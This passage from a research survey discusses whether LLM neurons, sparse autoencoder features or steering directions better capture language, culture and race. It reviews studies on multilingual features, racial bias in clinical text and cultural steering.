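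Ablation wouldn't reveal the problem. Zeroing the top 1% of neurons would leave the 400 in place, and the researcher might conclude that the model doesn't rely on separate neurons for this culture. If later layers use the sum, that conclusion would be misleading about the model, even though it holds for single neurons. Zeroing all 400 would remove the signal, along with whatever else those neurons carry.

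### Language features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the most common attempt to recover features from superposition. For an activation vector $x$, the network computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible while allowing only a few entries of $z$ to be active. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, so they have to find out afterwards what each one responds to.

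*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* describes a search through about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, which has about 131,000 MLP neurons. The researchers used the entropy score but had to replace the activity filter, because the 95th percentile of activation probability was only 0.0007. They kept features that were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts in one language, then excluded any that were at least half as active in another. This left 540 features for 15 languages, mostly in the middle and late layers.

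A language model wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it most. The descriptions predicted where the features would be active with a median accuracy of about 75%, compared with 50% by chance. Some descriptions are too narrow. One Korean feature is described as being about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but it had to be active in nearly every Korean text to be selected, so the description probably fits only its strongest activations. Learned features can also mix concepts, as neurons do. One "Japanese" feature was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words.

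The researchers compared these features with neurons chosen by LAPE. Suppressing a language's features raised perplexity mainly on that language, while suppressing its neurons had a smaller and less specific effect. They also tried to identify the language of a text by counting each language's active units. In Llama, features did almost as well as fastText, a standard language classifier, while neurons did poorly. In two Gemma 2 models, features and neurons both did roughly as well as fastText.

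The Llama comparison favours features in ways that have little to do with the choice of unit. It included only features tied to a single language, but LAPE allows languages to share neurons, so the neurons were bound to be less specific. The suppression method also suits neurons badly. It subtracts a multiple of each neuron's output vector, based on the neuron's highest gate activation. Where the up-projection is negative, the neuron is already subtracting that vector, so this would strengthen its contribution. A fairer test would apply the same selection rule to both kinds of unit and match the size of the changes.

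*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* provides further evidence that language features matter. It reports that removing features tied to one language significantly reduced the model's ability only in that language. However, using features instead of neurons doesn't solve the problem of script. Verma and colleagues also ran their romanisation test on learned features, and the features they selected were, if anything, tied more closely to script than the neurons were. In Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity between the neurons selected for the two scripts rose to about 0.3 in the middle layers, while the similarity between the features stayed low in every layer.

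### Features for culture and race

*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* combines many features into a "Cultural Embedding" for each culture instead of looking for one Egyptian or Italian feature. Steering a model with these embeddings brought out rarer cultural concepts than prompting alone, and also helped when the prompt already specified the culture. This suggests that models encode more about a culture than usually appears in their output. The results don't show that the features respond to culture alone, since a feature for Italian cuisine may mostly respond to the names of dishes.

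Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied race using hospital discharge summaries for Black and white patients, only 4.3% of which mention race. For each summary, they recorded the highest activation of every feature in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B, then trained a probe to predict the patient's race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to references to African Americans. On its own, it distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

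This "Black feature" was also active on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension, and on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. It could represent a stereotype as much as a group. The researchers had to reinterpret the features using clinical text because the existing labels could be misleading. For example, a feature labelled "vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart valve replacements.

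To test whether the Black feature affects answers, Ahsan and Wallace increased its activation and asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing features for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points. The researchers chose the steering strength partly to produce as many "yes" answers as possible, so these results are close to a worst case, but the effect was much larger for the Black feature than for the white ones. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason.

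Removing the feature worked well on a simple task. The researchers asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black:

| Condition | Model | Unchanged | Prompt asks to avoid stereotypes | Black feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

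Some of the drop could come from the autoencoder, because removing the feature also meant replacing the model's activations with imperfect reconstructions. Running the model on reconstructions with every feature left in would show how much of the drop this replacement causes.

Removing race-related features barely reduced bias on more realistic tasks. The models read a real patient's notes, with the race stated as Black or white, and judged whether the patient was at risk of a condition. In another task, they decided whether to give pain medication. The researchers measured bias as the difference between Black and white patients in the log-odds of "yes" over "no". This time they removed all the race-related features they could find, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The difference didn't change in three of the five tests, and in the other two it fell only from 0.18 to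 0.15 and from 0.51 to 0.46. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests, although the instruction over-corrected in the cocaine abuse test.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more dispersed in realistic tasks and entangled with clinical concepts. If so, learned features have the same problem as neurons, since a handful of them doesn't capture the attribute. Alternatively, the word "African-American" in the notes may have already influenced other tokens before the layer where they intervened. They also removed features from five layers at once, starting from the middle, without success, but this left out the early layers.

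### Steering with a single direction

Researchers can also estimate a vector from labelled prompts instead of selecting individual neurons, as Veselovsky and colleagues did to steer Gemma2-9b towards a culture. The table shows how often the model chose the locally appropriate one of two answers when asked in the local language. The third column uses the average of the vectors for the countries other than the one being tested.

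| Country | No steering | Average of other countries' vectors | Country's own vector | Country named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 68.4% | 77.7% | 88.3% |
| France | 59.7% | 63.8% | 67.2% | 89.5% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 69.1% | 74.4% | 85.8% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 91.3% |
| United States | 59.9% | 66.4% | 74.3% | 89.5% |

A country's own vector worked best, but the average of the other countries' vectors produced 40% to 84% of that improvement. Much of the "Turkish direction" is therefore not specific to Turkey. It seems to make the model give an answer that suits the place suggested by the language, whatever that place is. Directions, like neurons, need to be compared with those for other cultures.

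One of the two options was always American, so the researchers warn that a vector might only encode "choose the non-American answer". The last row of the table is evidence against this, because a vector built from the four other countries made the model choose American answers more often when asked in English. The researchers saw a similar improvement when every option came from a different culture.

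Steering had an advantage over naming the country when the model wrote stories. In Turkish, naming the country raised the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt from 0.396 to 0.434, while steering raised it only to 0.411. Another language model also rated the steered stories as less stereotypical.

Steering along a direction can change the values a model expresses as well as its factual answers. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports moving three models along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. Reversing the direction reversed the shift. Increasing the steering strength beyond about 0.5 to 0.6 moved the models no further.

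These results show that culture corresponds at least partly to directions in the residual stream, but they don't show whether it is spread over many neurons. Twenty MLP neurons could write a given direction as well as twenty thousand could. Researchers have to look inside the MLP blocks to find out how many neurons are involved.

### The case for neurons

Neurons are practical units to study because they are already part of the model. Researchers don't have to train anything to find them, and removing one is a precisely defined operation. Ablation results such as those of Yamamoto and colleagues also show that small sets of neurons can strongly affect how a model answers cultural questions.

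Neurons have often compared poorly with learned features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The features were significantly easier to interpret and, in a related test, more specific. But researchers looking for culture neurons don't pick them at random, and a model could have a few thousand clear neurons even if most of its neurons are uninterpretable.

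Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons often measured the wrong activations, using the MLP block's output after the hidden layer has been projected back down. The non-linear function acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons, but nothing comparable applies to the output coordinates.

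They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to choose between "is" and "are". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the top ones, and replaced all the others of the same kind with their average activations. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, the faithfulness of a set of units $C$ is

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

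where $\varnothing$ means that all the units are at their averages. With neurons, they needed about a hundredth as many units as with coordinates of the MLP output. After they also switched to a better way of estimating effects, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, which is as compact as the result with autoencoder features. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be even smaller.

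This is good evidence that models don't always spread information over thousands of neurons. But grammatical number is much simpler than culture, since it has two values and directly affects the next word. The result also supports choosing neurons by their effect, as CULNIG does, but gives little support for choosing them by how often they fire.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders (networks that imitate an MLP block) and found that many of the learned features were essentially single neurons. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7). In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features made up 58% to 83% of all feature activations. Early layers often had few of them.

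Neuron features also reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. Based on their counts for transcoders with about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features had a close match in the second run, compared with about 9% of the others. They conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. That conclusion is too strong for the largest transcoders, which have a million features, because about half of the features that reappeared in them did not match a neuron.

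Variation between runs is a serious problem for claims that a model has "an Iranian feature", because another autoencoder trained on the same model might not have it. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely measure consistency between runs, and report that a suitable design can reach 0.80. The training text may matter too. Several of these studies used autoencoders for Gemma 2 that were trained mainly on English, which could leave them with few features for other languages and cultures.

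Autoencoders and transcoders also lose information, though it isn't always clear how much this matters. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and added a small trained correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder. The transcoder reproduced the MLP's output more accurately, so some of what it captured apparently had little effect on the predictions.

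These results suggest a weakness in scores such as LAPE and ConAct, which count every activation above zero. A neuron's strongest activations were about as consistent in meaning as those of a learned feature, but its weaker ones were much more mixed. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were active only about a third as often as the neurons they matched. Counting only a neuron's strongest activations, and treating positive and negative ones separately, might therefore bring many of the benefits of learned features without any training.

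Neurons were clearly worse than transcoder features at representing very specific things. The researchers tested 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the best unit for each was most active on the phrase itself. This held for 75.6% of the transcoder features but almost none of the neurons. Much cultural knowledge involves specific names like Croke Park, a stadium in Dublin. Neurons may be a reasonable unit for studying language or the general topic of a text, but a poor one for studying a particular festival or dish.

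When labels are available, directions learned from them may be a better choice than neurons or autoencoder features. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods of locating the variables a model uses to solve a task. A supervised method, which learns directions from examples of the variable, did best. Autoencoder features did no better than "neurons", which in this paper are the raw coordinates of a hidden vector, not MLP neurons. Researchers studying culture, gender or race already have labels, so they could use a supervised method. But it would also learn whatever varies with the label, just as the probe that Hu and colleagues trained on hospital notes learned that Russian speakers are White.
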